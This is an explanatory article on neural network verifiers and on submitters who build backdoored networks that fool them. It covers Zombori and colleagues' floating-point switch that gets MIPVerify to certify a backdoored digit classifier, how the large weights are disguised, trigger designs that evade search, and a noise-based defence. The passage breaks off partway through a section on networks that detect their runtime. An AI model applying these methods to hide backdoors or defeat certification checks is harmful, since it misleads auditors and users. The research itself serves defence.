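# Networks and inputs built to fool neural network verifiers

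## What a verifier promises and what a hostile submitter can control

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which training sets so that the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers mostly judge the trained network by running it on further examples, which measures its performance on typical inputs but doesn't show what happens on inputs nobody tried. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2014 that even a very small change to an image can make a classifier give a different answer. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

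A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds at every point in the region, including inputs the network will never be run on. The submitter is the party that supplies the network to be checked, and sometimes also the property, the test points or the tools.

### The statement to prove

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, give the problem in its usual form. The network $f$ turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, and a second function $s$ turns that list into a single score, $h(x) = s(f(x))$. For a region $\mathcal{C}$, the verifier has to prove

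$$\forall x \in \mathcal{C}: \quad h(x) > 0.$$

Any $x$ in $\mathcal{C}$ with $h(x) \le 0$ is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the claim.

The case that researchers study most is local robustness. A classifier produces one score per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. Take an input $x_0$ with label $y$, say a scan of a handwritten 7. The region is the ε-ball around it, meaning every input whose coordinates each lie within $\epsilon$ of those of $x_0$. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, each pixel may move by up to a tenth of the full range, independently of the others. The score is the margin between the right logit and its closest rival:

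$$h(x) = \min_{i \neq y} \left( f_y(x) - f_i(x) \right).$$

If the margin stays positive throughout the ball, no permitted change to the image alters the label.

A proof of this kind covers one ball around one input. Statements about a whole classifier are tallies of these individual results. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) produced such a tally for a classifier of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for the rest. The tally proves nothing about images outside the test set.

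### Soundness and completeness

A verifier returns one of three verdicts: verified, falsified or unknown. Many tools use terms from logic solvers instead. Their property file describes a counterexample, so "unsat" (no such input exists) means verified, and "sat" means falsified.

A verifier is sound if it never reports "verified" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides the question. Someone who relies on a verdict needs soundness first, because an unsound verifier sometimes answers "verified" about a network that fails, which is worse than the "unknown" an incomplete one sometimes gives. Completeness alone is easy to achieve. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a plain search for counterexamples that answers "true" whenever it finds nothing is complete, since it never misses a true property, but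 unsound.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every query only if it has enough time. As Tjeng and colleagues note, a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and settles only a fraction of the queries, though the user can raise that fraction by allowing more time.

### How verifiers work, on a network of two neurons

Verification is hard because networks contain nonlinear steps. The most common is the ReLU, $\max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLUs turn verification from an easy linear programming problem into an NP-hard one, so no known method stays fast on every large network.

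Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use an example small enough to work by hand. Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each range over $[-2, 2]$. Two neurons compute

$$\hat a = x_1 + x_2, \quad \hat b = -x_1 - x_2, \quad a = \max(\hat a, 0), \quad b = \max(\hat b, 0),$$

and the output is $y = -a - b$. The claim to prove is $y > -5$. Since $\hat b$ is just $-\hat a$, at most one neuron is active at a time, and $y$ equals $-|x_1 + x_2|$. Its true minimum is $-4$, at the corners $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$. So the claim is true, and what matters is whether a given method can prove it.

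Bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on every neuron, layer by layer. The crudest version uses plain intervals:

1. Both inputs lie in $[-2, 2]$, so $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ each lie in $[-4, 4]$.
2. After the ReLU, $a$ and $b$ each lie in $[0, 4]$.
3. The output $y = -a - b$ therefore lies in $[-8, 0]$.

The lower bound of $-8$ is sound because $y$ never goes below it, but it is too loose to exclude $-5$, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is loose because interval arithmetic allows $a$ and $b$ to both equal 4 at once, which would require $x_1 + x_2$ to be both 4 and $-4$.

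Better versions keep track of how each neuron depends on the earlier ones. A ReLU is called unstable if its input can take either sign. If that input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the output never rises above the straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. Here $l = -4$ and $u = 4$, so $a \le (\hat a + 4)/2$ and $b \le (\hat b + 4)/2 = (-\hat a + 4)/2$. Adding the two cancels $\hat a$ and gives $a + b \le 4$. Hence $y \ge -4$, and the claim is verified. The method is fast because the line is linear, but the line is also looser than the ReLU it replaces. On larger networks this looseness accumulates through the layers, and the bounds can fail to prove true claims.

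Branch and bound fixes that by splitting the problem and bounding each piece. With plain intervals again, splitting the square at $x_1 = 0$ puts $\hat a$ in $[-2, 4]$ and $\hat b$ in $[-4, 2]$ on the right half, so $y \ge -4 - 2 = -6$. This improves on $-8$ but doesn't yet prove the claim. Splitting again at $x_2 = 0$ gives four quarters. Where the inputs have the same sign, one neuron outputs 0 and the other at most 4, and where the signs differ, both output at most 2. So $y \ge -4$ in every quarter, and because the quarters cover the square, the claim holds.

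A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating "ReLU active" and "ReLU inactive" as separate cases, but splitting alone may not tighten the bound. If the first neuron is active, then $\hat a \ge 0$, so $b$ must be zero, but plain interval arithmetic still has $b$ in $[0, 4]$ and returns $-8$ as before. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the same problem in modern bound propagation, which bounds neurons independently. It also describes a remedy, β-CROWN, which adds the split conditions to the bound through extra multipliers, which it optimises.

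The search can also end in a refutation. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, trace a run on another small network, where the bound must be positive to prove the property. The first bound is $-2.1$, but the suspect input that comes with it satisfies the property when run through the real network, so it is a false alarm caused by the loose bounds. Splitting gives two pieces with bounds of $-2$ and $-1.8$, both also false alarms. Of the four pieces after the next split, two pass with 0.4, one raises another false alarm at $-0.3$, and the last, at $-1.4$, comes with an input that does violate the property. The verifier then stops and reports "falsified".

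The other main family encodes the network exactly, as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP): linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole-number values. For the first neuron of the toy network, Tjeng and colleagues' encoding uses a switch $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$a \ge 0, \quad a \ge \hat a, \quad a \le 4\delta, \quad a \le \hat a + 4(1 - \delta).$$

Setting $\delta = 0$ forces $a = 0$ and $\hat a \le 0$, while setting $\delta = 1$ forces $a = \hat a$ and $\hat a \ge 0$, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. A general-purpose solver then minimizes $y$ over all settings of the switches. With one neuron on and the other off, the minimum is $-4$. With both on or both off, $x_1 + x_2$ and $y$ must both be 0. The overall minimum is therefore $-4$, which verifies the claim.

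Each unstable ReLU needs a switch, which can double the number of cases. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the complexity of MIPVerify, the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built, as exponential in the number of unstable ReLUs. In practice, MIPVerify reduces that number by first tightening the bounds. If the bounds show that a ReLU is always on or always off over the region, it needs no switch. Tjeng and colleagues found this to be true of a large fraction of ReLUs, which is how they handled networks with over 100,000 of them.

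Before doing any of this heavy computation, many verifiers search for a counterexample, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a point in the region and repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the score, moving back inside whenever a step leaves the region. If the claim about the toy network had been $y > -3$, PGD starting from $(1, 0)$ would have reached the corner $(2, 2)$, found $y = -4$ and disproved the claim. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove the claim, so the verifier then moves on to the proof.

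Current tools combine these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won the field's annual contest this year. It used bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors, plus a MILP formulation for smaller networks.

### Roundoff

All the arithmetic above was exact, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to $2^{53}$ but only some of those beyond. Just above $2^{54}$, the numbers it can represent are 4 apart.

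Computed from left to right, $2^{54} + 1 - 2^{54}$ gives 0, because the machine cannot store $2^{54} + 1$ and rounds it to $2^{54}$. Reordering the sum as $2^{54} - 2^{54} + 1$ gives the correct answer, 1. The result also depends on precision. Szász and colleagues give the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which comes to 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit one.

A neuron adds up a long list of weighted inputs. The mathematical description of a network does not fix the order of addition, which depends on the software library, the chip and how the chip divides the work among parallel units. A verdict might therefore be about the network in exact arithmetic or the network as some machine executes it. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the exact network and practically sound if they hold for the executed one, and they prove that theoretical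 soundness does not guarantee practical soundness.

The verifier also rounds its calculations. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) observe that most complete verifiers use floating point internally without hard guarantees of precision. This rarely matters much for an ordinary trained network, because its weights tolerate small disturbances, but an attacker can build a network that does not tolerate them. Zombori and colleagues used a rounding error that loses a 1 to hide a backdoor from MIPVerify. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern, the trigger, switches on.

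### Attacking the network and attacking the checker

In an ordinary adversarial example, someone attacks a network by altering an image so that the network mislabels it. A sound verifier, given that network and a region containing the altered image, would return "falsified" or at worst "unknown".

An attack on the verifier instead targets the person who relies on its verdict. The attacker wants the verifier to answer "verified" for a network that misbehaves. That verdict can be false because the verifier missed a counterexample inside the region. Soundness protects against this, but not against a verdict that is true and worthless, for instance when the network is robust around every input the verifier examined but has a backdoor somewhere else.

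Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, distinguish two attackers by what they control. The weaker one can choose only the inputs to a fixed network, while the stronger one also chooses the network's weights and architecture. They argue that the stronger assumption is practical because someone may decide whether to accept an untrusted network by verifying its robustness. Zombori and colleagues consider the same situation on a larger scale, where a designated authority uses verification as part of its procedure for certifying AI systems.

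Parts of that procedure already exist. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is an international standard on how to select and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties. In aviation, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint project of the European regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, and concluded that such methods can serve several of EASA's certification objectives. So far, the hostile applicant appears only in research papers, where Zombori, Jia, Szász and their co-authors built attacks to show that they work.

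Studies of data poisoning usually assume that an outsider corrupts some of the training data and that the company training the model is the victim. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) reverses these roles for certification, with the model provider as the adversary and an external auditor as the defender. The provider can corrupt any amount of the training data, including all of it.

### What the submitter may control

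A verdict depends on more than the network, and a hostile submitter may have a hand in any of the following.

- The weights. Nothing obliges a submitter to obtain them by training; it can set them by hand, one at a time.
- The architecture and operators: how many layers there are, how they connect, and which mathematical operations the network file calls for.
- The property file, which fixes the region and the condition. If the region is empty, no counterexample can exist in it, and "unsat" is the correct answer for any network whatever.
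- The test points, that is, the inputs around which the verifier checks local robustness.
- The random seed, where a certificate rests on sampling, as in randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and counts the votes.
- The tool and its settings, among them the time limit and the numerical precision.
- The runtime, meaning the software and hardware that execute the network after the check. Zombori and colleagues note that the creator of a network can control this in actual use, because verification covers the structure of the network and leaves out details such as the order of addition. Jia and Rinard tested five implementations of one standard operation within a single software framework, PyTorch, and found that they usually differ in their rounding errors.

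How much of this a submitter controls depends on who runs the check. At VNN-COMP, the organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines, while the tools' developers choose the parameters. An auditor of a proprietary model may see neither the model nor its training data, in which case the provider can control nearly everything on the list.

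## A backdoored network that a complete verifier certifies as robust

In exact arithmetic, MIPVerify can't miss a counterexample. But Zombori and colleagues built a six-neuron network for which it returns "verified" even though half of the region consists of counterexamples. They then attached the six neurons to an ordinary digit classifier as the switch for a backdoor. In this attack, the submitter sets some weights by hand and controls the runtime.

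### The switch

The small network takes one number $x$ between 0 and 1 and decides whether it lies below or above 0.5. Every neuron is a ReLU:

$$A = \max(x - 0.5,\ 0), \quad B = \max(\sigma A + 1,\ 0), \quad B' = \max(0 + 1,\ 0) = 1,$$

$$C = \max(\omega B - \omega B' + 1,\ 0), \quad D_1 = C, \quad D_2 = \max(1 - 2C,\ 0).$$

The network assigns the input to class 1 if $D_1$ is at least as large as $D_2$, and to class 2 otherwise. The neuron $B'$ always outputs 1, because its only incoming signal is zero. The two free parameters are $\sigma$, a negative slope, and $\omega$, a very large weight. Zombori and colleagues illustrate the network with $\sigma = -3$ and $\omega = 10^{17}$.

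At $x = 0.25$, neuron $A$ outputs 0, so $B$ outputs 1. The two large terms in $C$ cancel, leaving the bias of 1, so the network assigns the input to class 1. At $x = 0.75$, $A$ outputs 0.25 and $B$ outputs $-3 \times 0.25 + 1 = 0.25$. The large terms no longer cancel, and the sum is about $-7.5 \times 10^{16}$. The ReLU turns this into 0, so the network assigns the input to class 2.

Suppose the machine adds the three terms of $C$ in a different order and the 1 disappears next to $10^{17}$, as in the roundoff examples above. This doesn't change the class at $x = 0.75$, but it does at $x = 0.25$.

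| | $x = 0.25$, exact | $x = 0.25$, 1 lost | $x = 0.75$, exact | $x = 0.75$, 1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $B$ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum inside $C$ | 1 | 0 | $-7.5 \times 10^{16} + 1$ | $-7.5 \times 10^{16}$ |
| $C$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $D_1$, $D_2$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Class | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Losing the 1 makes the whole range from 0 to 1 appear to belong to class 2, which removes the other class altogether. This is a larger effect than one might expect from an attack that uses roundoff. Roundoff normally changes only the last digits of a result, which might be enough to move an input across a nearby decision boundary.

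The slope $\sigma$ must be below $-2$ for $B$ to cover the full range from 1 down to 0, because $A$ is never more than 0.5. $C$ drops far more abruptly. With these values, it reaches zero once $x$ exceeds 0.5 by $1/(3\omega)$, or about $3 \times 10^{-18}$, which is less than the gap between neighbouring 64-bit numbers at that point. In practice, $C$ is therefore a step function, with no slope that a gradient search could follow.

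Zombori and colleagues assume that the deployed network adds the bias last. Then $\omega - \omega$ gives exactly 0, adding 1 gives 1, and the deployed network behaves as it would in exact arithmetic. Only the verifier makes an error, so its verdict is wrong about both the exact network and the network as executed. A runtime that added the bias earlier would disable this version of the switch. In his doctoral thesis, *Development and Application of Global Optimization Methods* (2025), Zombori notes that a slightly larger network can force the order of addition regardless of how the software orders the sum within a layer.

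### Why the solver loses the 1

MIPVerify gives the MILP solver a constraint stating that the input of $C$ equals $\omega B - \omega B' + 1$, rather than running the network. The solver's heuristics determine which additions it performs and in what order. Many of these heuristics are proprietary in commercial solvers, so neither the user nor the developer of the verifier can inspect them. MIPVerify uses the commercial solver Gurobi by default. *Solver Parameters to Manage Numerical Issues*, from Gurobi's manual, explains that a "presolve" stage makes a model smaller and easier to solve before the main search, and warns that this stage can contribute to numerical trouble.

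Another page of the manual, Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, recommends keeping a model's coefficients within six orders of magnitude to keep rounding errors small. The switch has a constraint that contains both 1 and $10^{17}$.

The same page shows what can happen to a model outside the recommended range. Its example rescales the columns of a model with a known optimum by random factors, which in theory changes nothing. With factors of up to $10^7$, the solver still finds the optimum, though it needs many more steps and prints warnings. With factors of up to $10^8$, it stops almost at once and reports "Infeasible or unbounded model". Gurobi attributes this to fixed tolerances and the changed geometry of the problem, not to a bug.

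This kind of failure is dangerous in a verifier. MIPVerify treats "infeasible" as "verified", so if numerical errors cause the solver to wrongly report "infeasible", MIPVerify issues a false certificate.

To test how reliably the attack works, Zombori and colleagues drew 500 random values of $\sigma$ between $-15$ and $-2$ and combined each with 17 values of $\omega$, the powers of two from $2^{54}$ to $2^{70}$. For each of the resulting 8,500 networks, they used MIPVerify to check whether the point $x = 0.75$ had a counterexample within a distance of 1, which covers the whole input range. A counterexample always exists, since any $x$ below 0.5 is one. They ran the test with two commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, and the open-source solver GLPK. All three reported every problem infeasible.

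A perfect score is surprising for an attack that depends on the unpredictable order of operations inside three different programs. Zombori later traced much of it to the tightening of bounds before the final search. In many of the runs, the bounds wrongly showed $C$ to be always off, so MIPVerify replaced it with the constant 0. This removed class 1 from the model, so even a perfect solver would correctly report no counterexample in it. In later experiments, the tightening sometimes left $C$ in place, but the solver still failed to find a feasible solution.

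### Hiding the large weights

A weight of $10^{17}$ is easy to spot in a network file, and so is a neuron whose input is always zero. An auditor might also notice the warning that the solver, Gurobi, logs when a model's coefficients cover too wide a range. Zombori and colleagues therefore rebuilt the switch without these features.

They replaced the constant zero with the output of a neuron that computes $\max(x - 2, 0)$. Since $x$ never exceeds 1, this neuron always outputs zero, but its weights look normal. Then they spread $\omega$ over a chain of $n$ extra layers, so that the signal grows gradually and the product of the weights is $\omega$. A second chain does the same for $-\omega$. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with mean $\omega^{1/n}$ and a standard deviation of a quarter of the mean, redrew any negative ones, and set the last weight of each chain to make the product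 correct. For $\omega = 2^{54}$, the mean weight is about 6.5 with 20 layers and about 2.1 with 50.

The two products have to agree to the last bit, or the large terms in $C$ won't cancel. Because every multiplication rounds, the products sometimes differ, but the first attempt succeeded in at least 70% of cases. An attacker whose chains don't match can try another random seed.

With $\omega$ above $2^{54}$, the disguised switch misled MIPVerify in every test, whichever solver it used. At exactly $2^{54}$, at least one of the three solvers found the counterexample for a few networks. Across the five ranges of $\sigma$ that Zombori and colleagues report, 92.3% to 98.6% of the 20-layer networks and 95.9% to 98.7% of the 50-layer networks got past all three solvers.

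Gurobi's manual describes the same manoeuvre as a mistake users make. A user who has been told to avoid a coefficient of $10^6$ might replace it with a chain of six constraints, each with a coefficient of 10. Gurobi calls this alternative "simple (but useless)". The coefficients are smaller, but a violation within the solver's tolerance at one end of the chain can still grow a millionfold by the other. An attacker can split a large weight in the same way to hide it while keeping the instability the attack needs.

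Zombori and colleagues argue only that hiding the backdoor takes modest effort, not that their disguise is undetectable. For example, all the chain weights are positive, which is unusual. To disguise this, the researchers suggest adding negative weights that lead to "garbage" neurons with no effect on the output. An attacker could also copy the weight distribution of the network that hosts the switch. The researchers expect an arms race between people who hide such structures and people who look for them.

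### A backdoor in a digit classifier

Six neurons that sort numbers into two halves have no practical use. To show that the switch matters in practice, Zombori and colleagues built it into WK17a, a classifier of MNIST digits that earlier researchers had trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. WK17a has two convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, followed by a layer of 100 neurons and the ten logits. Tjeng and colleagues had already verified this network with MIPVerify, which provided a published result for comparison.

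The trigger is the top-left pixel, which is 0 in every MNIST image. The backdoor switches on when this pixel exceeds 0.05.

1. The first neuron computes $\max(1 - 20p, 0)$ from the top-left pixel $p$. It outputs 1 for an ordinary image and falls to 0 when $p$ reaches 0.05.
2. The rest of the switch is as before. $C$ outputs 1 when the first neuron outputs 0, which now means that the trigger is present, and 0 otherwise.
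3. The logits of WK17a are always smaller than 1,000 in absolute value, as Zombori and colleagues found by measuring them. Adding 1,000 to each makes them all positive, so they can pass through further ReLUs unchanged.
4. The next layer holds two copies of the ten logits. One is in the original order, and in the other each score has moved up by one place, so that the score for 7 sits where the score for 8 should be.
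5. The switch subtracts 2,000 from every number in one of the copies, which makes them negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. It suppresses the shifted copy if there is no trigger and the original copy if there is one.
6. The last layer adds the two copies. Since one of them is zero, the result is the other.

Without the trigger, the network gives exactly the same labels as WK17a. The trigger shifts each label by one, so a 7 becomes an 8 and a 9 becomes a 0. This shift is only an example, and such a backdoor could set off any behaviour the attacker chooses. Zombori reports that, across the whole test set, the finished network's output vectors on ordinary images were identical to the original's, and the labels rotated every time the trigger was present.

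Zombori and colleagues then ran MIPVerify with Gurobi on the 10,000 test images, at a radius of 0.1. It reported an adversarial error of 4.38%, meaning that 438 images were misclassified or had a counterexample within the radius, and it certified the other 9,562 as robust. Tjeng and colleagues had reported the same error for the clean network. The true error for the backdoored network is 100%, because raising the top-left pixel to just above 0.05, well within the allowed change of 0.1, turns any correct label into a wrong one.

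Half of every ball that MIPVerify examined consisted of triggered images, because the top-left pixel can range from 0 to 0.1 and the backdoor is active when that pixel is above 0.05.

### Four other verifiers

Zombori and colleagues also tried the attack on four other verifiers. They call these measurements preliminary. They ran the public code without tuning it and changed only what was needed to load their networks. All the "safe" verdicts below are wrong.

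| Verifier | Six-neuron switch | Backdoored digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | Found the counterexample at every setting | Cannot process convolutional layers |
| Neurify | Missed it at radii above about 0.85 | "Safe" for all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | Found it, but missed it in a modified switch | "Safe" for 180 of 980 images, "unknown" for 800 |
| RefinePoly | Not run | "Safe" for 33 of 980 images, undecided on the rest |

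ReluVal, the only one that the attack didn't mislead, computes with intervals and rounds their ends outward so that they still contain the true value after roundoff. This is the right way to guard against losing the 1, but Zombori and colleagues found in its code that it widens the intervals by a fixed constant, regardless of the numbers involved, and computes some coefficients without any such protection. They think someone could probably design an attack specifically for ReluVal.

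The Neurify result is the most dramatic in the table and the hardest to interpret. Neurify is a faster successor of ReluVal that also solves linear programs, which made it likely to be fooled. However, its bounds on the backdoored network included infinities and "not a number" values, so the wrong verdicts may come from an ordinary bug. Even on the clean classifier, Neurify gave error messages for some images and never finished on others.

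The original switch did not fool nnenum, which tracks the exact geometric shape of the set of reachable values. Zombori and colleagues added one neuron, so that $C$ was 1 only between 0.475 and 0.5 instead of everywhere below 0.5. With this change, nnenum returned "safe" for the point 0.55 with a radius of 0.1.

RefinePoly gave the fewest wrong answers, but they may be the most worrying, because it combines MILP with DeepPoly, a bound propagation method whose developers claim that it accounts for floating-point arithmetic. On the clean network it verified 928 of the 980 images that the network classifies correctly. On the backdoored one it reached no verdict on nearly all of them, which is safe, but it still certified 33. Zombori and colleagues couldn't exactly reproduce RefinePoly's published results on clean networks, and they warn that their test may not be entirely accurate. The four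 results make it plausible that the weakness extends beyond MIPVerify, but they don't measure how vulnerable any one tool is.

### Searching for the trigger

On the backdoored classifier, searching for counterexamples did better than the verifier. PGD, run for 40 steps per image, found counterexamples for more than 30% of the images. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a random misclassified point and moves back towards the original image, found them for more than 90%.

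The switch's output is flat on both sides of the step, so it provides no gradient to lead PGD to the trigger. But PGD follows the gradient of the whole network, and the original WK17a also contributes a gradient at the top-left pixel. On many images this gradient favours a brighter pixel, so PGD brightens it and activates the backdoor by accident. The Brendel–Bethge attack is even more likely to activate it, because a random starting image almost certainly has a top-left pixel above 0.05.

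An auditor who ran both tools would therefore find counterexamples for 30% of the images, even though the verifier had proved that at most 4.38% could have one. The attacker can avoid this contradiction by using a more complicated trigger. Zombori and colleagues extended the trigger to the 3×3 block in the top-left corner, where about half of the pixels must be above 0.05 and the others below. The success rates of both searches then fell to under 3%, the same as on the clean network.

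Zombori calculates that a random point in the region meets the condition for any one pixel with probability one half, because each of the nine pixels can range from 0 to 0.1. It meets all nine conditions with probability $1/2^9$, or 1 in 512. There is no reason to expect the clean network's gradient to push the nine pixels towards a checkerboard. An attacker could also use a small pattern-recognising network to operate the switch, so that almost any symbol could be the trigger.

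### Adding noise to the weights

Zombori and colleagues think that having the verifier calculate with more digits than the network uses might stop their attack but would allow the reverse one, in which the network relies on a roundoff error that occurs in deployment but not in the more precise verifier. They make the same objection to MILP solvers that use exact fractions, which can miss outputs that the executed network reaches only because it rounds. These solvers are also very slow.

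The defence that Zombori and colleagues propose instead is to disturb the network slightly before verifying it. They replace every weight and bias $w$ with

$$\hat w = w\,(1 + u), \quad u \text{ uniform between } -\eta \text{ and } \eta,$$

with a fresh random $u$ for each parameter. An ordinary network tolerates this easily. The switch does not, because it needs two numbers of the order of $10^{16}$ to cancel exactly.

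Take an input $x$ clearly below 0.5, so that $A$ is 0. With noise, $B$ outputs $1 + u_0$ instead of 1, $B'$ outputs $1 + u_3$, and the two large weights become $\omega(1 + u_1)$ and $-\omega(1 + u_2)$. The sum inside $C$ is then

$$\omega(1 + u_1)(1 + u_0) - \omega(1 + u_2)(1 + u_3) + (1 + u_4) \approx \omega\,(u_0 + u_1 - u_2 - u_3) + 1.$$

For $\omega = 2^{54}$ and $\eta = 10^{-9}$, the product $\omega\eta$ is about 18 million, so the sum can fall anywhere within about 72 million of 1. The bias, which previously decided the outcome, now decides the sign only if the sum lands between 0 and 1, which has a probability of roughly one in 54 million. Because the distribution is symmetric around 1, the sum is positive or negative with a probability of almost exactly one half each.

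If the sum is negative, the ReLU sets $C$ to 0. Larger values of $x$ only make the sum more negative, so $C$ is 0 for every input. The switch therefore stays off, and a backdoor that depends on it can no longer be triggered.

If the sum is positive, the switch still works, but $C$ now outputs something like 5 million instead of 1. The solver may still lose a 1 to roundoff error, but a loss that small no longer determines whether $C$ is active, so the verifier can find the counterexample. The same applies to the disguised switch, where the noise on the individual weights accumulates along the chain and increases the imbalance by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$.

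The noise must be small enough to barely affect a network without a backdoor, but large enough that $\omega\eta$ is much greater than 1. A wide range of noise levels satisfies both conditions. WK17a's accuracy stays at 98.11% with noise of up to $10^{-4}$ and drops only to 97.88% with noise of $10^{-1}$. Its robustness is also stable. MIPVerify returned the same result for every test image after noise of $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-6}$, and at $10^{-3}$ the adversarial error moved only from 4.38% to 4.37%.

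The backdoored network is more sensitive to noise. Its accuracy drops to 37.44% at $10^{-2}$ and to 11.18%, little better than guessing, at $10^{-1}$. Zombori explains this by the 1,000 added to each logit. One per cent of 1,000 is 10, as large as the differences between the scores the network needs to compare. An auditor could therefore treat a collapse in accuracy under mild noise as a warning sign, but an attacker who knew this could avoid it by arranging the layers differently.

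In the tests of the defence, Zombori and colleagues kept only those disturbed networks in which the switch still worked, since the others were harmless. On the six-neuron network and its disguised versions, MIPVerify with Gurobi then found the counterexample every time. On the backdoored digit classifier it did so for most of the test images, depending on the noise:

| Relative noise $\eta$ | Images on which MIPVerify found a counterexample |
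|---|---|
| none | 4.38% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 75.85% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 91.03% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 98.3% |

Any of the three lower figures is enough to reveal that the network has a backdoor, because no classifier without one would jump from 4.38% to 75% after a disturbance that barely changes its accuracy. The figures are less reliable as a guarantee for a particular image. Even at the best setting, MIPVerify failed to find a counterexample for 1.7% of the images, although every image has one.

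The smallest noise works best, which is odd because the argument above only requires $\omega\eta$ to be large. Zombori has no firm explanation, but suspects that stronger noise leaves a larger imbalance between the two big terms, somewhere between $10^8$ and $10^{14}$, and that numbers of this size cause new numerical problems for the solver. These problems would partly offset the benefit of the defence.

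Each draw of the noise has a 50% chance of disabling the backdoor, so one clean result doesn't show that the submitted network has no backdoor. Zombori and colleagues offer two ways around this. The auditor can repeat the check with fresh noise, since the chance that ten draws all disable the backdoor is about one in a thousand. Or the auditor can approve the disturbed network instead of the submitted one, and the approval is then correct if the noise has disabled the backdoor. The second option requires enough control over deployment to ensure that the disturbed network is the one used.

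### What the noise does not fix

The defence targets only the exact cancellation of two huge numbers. Zombori and colleagues conjecture that other numerical attacks are possible, and Zombori's thesis lists some places to look for them.

One is the scale of the hidden layers. If all the weights and biases that feed a ReLU layer are multiplied by 1,000 and the weights that leave it are divided by 1,000, the network computes the same function, but the solver has a different numerical problem to solve. Gurobi accepts a constraint as satisfied if the violation is at most $10^{-6}$, regardless of the size of the numbers involved. This tolerance is generous for values around 1, but for values around $10^{10}$ ordinary roundoff exceeds it and can lead the solver to reject a true solution. Zombori argues that a submitter can therefore control how strictly the solver applies its constraints by choosing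 the scale. An overly strict constraint can exclude the part of the region that contains the counterexample. Small relative noise on the weights doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the scale unchanged.

The step that turned $C$ into a constant is a second weak point. If a single bound comes out slightly too low, the verifier removes a working neuron from the model along with everything that depends on it, and no later step can restore the neuron.

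Zombori tried to repair MIPVerify by widening the bounds and constraints to allow for an estimated roundoff error, which added negligible computing time. The repaired version reported the backdoored network as "possibly adversarial" on all of the first 100 test images. But the suspect inputs it returned were harmless when he ran them through the network, and only 9 of the 100 were far enough from the original image to reach the trigger, so the tool flagged the network without finding the backdoor. The thesis gives only running times for the clean network, so it doesn't show how often the repaired version would flag that network too. Zombori's own software has a category for networks it has proved safe, but none of his algorithms ever uses it.

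MIPVerify's documentation still offers users a proof that no adversarial example exists within a bounded family of perturbations, and it recommends Gurobi or the open-source solver HiGHS.

Zombori and colleagues conclude that a reliable verifier has to model the network as the machine executes it, including the number format and the order of every addition. They expect that somebody can build a network to exploit any difference between the model and the execution. If a verifier did model the execution this closely, each verdict would apply to only one implementation. On parallel hardware, even one implementation can carry out the same addition in exponentially many ways, and the verifier would have to cover them all.

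## Networks that behave differently where they are deployed

The 2021 switch worked because the verifier's arithmetic lost a 1 that the deployed network's arithmetic kept. Szász and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that switch, then built networks that detect the precision of the arithmetic or the order in which the machine adds numbers, so they don't depend on a numerical mistake by the verifier. Such a network can be harmless on the auditor's machine and backdoored on the customer's, with no trigger in the input. The verifier may analyse the computation on the auditor's machine correctly and still issue a certificate that is false on the customer's.

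### Correct bounds that miss the output

ReluVal uses outward-rounded intervals, which protect it against the 2021 switch. If these intervals allow for every rounding error, they always contain the exact result, so they are theoretically sound. But Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants are not practically sound.

In slides about the paper, Szász (2025) gives a small example, in which the exact answer is $2^{53} + 2$. Just above $2^{53}$, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are 2 apart, so $2^{53} + 1$ falls halfway between two of them. The standard rounding rule sends it down to $2^{53}$. Adding 1 and 1 to $2^{53}$ therefore gives different results in different orders:

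| Order of addition | Result on the machine | Interval computed in that order |
|---|---|---|
| $(2^{53} + 1) + 1$ | $2^{53}$ | $[2^{53},\ 2^{53} + 4]$ |
| $(1 + 1) + 2^{53}$ | $2^{53} + 2$ | $[2^{53} + 2,\ 2^{53} + 2]$ |

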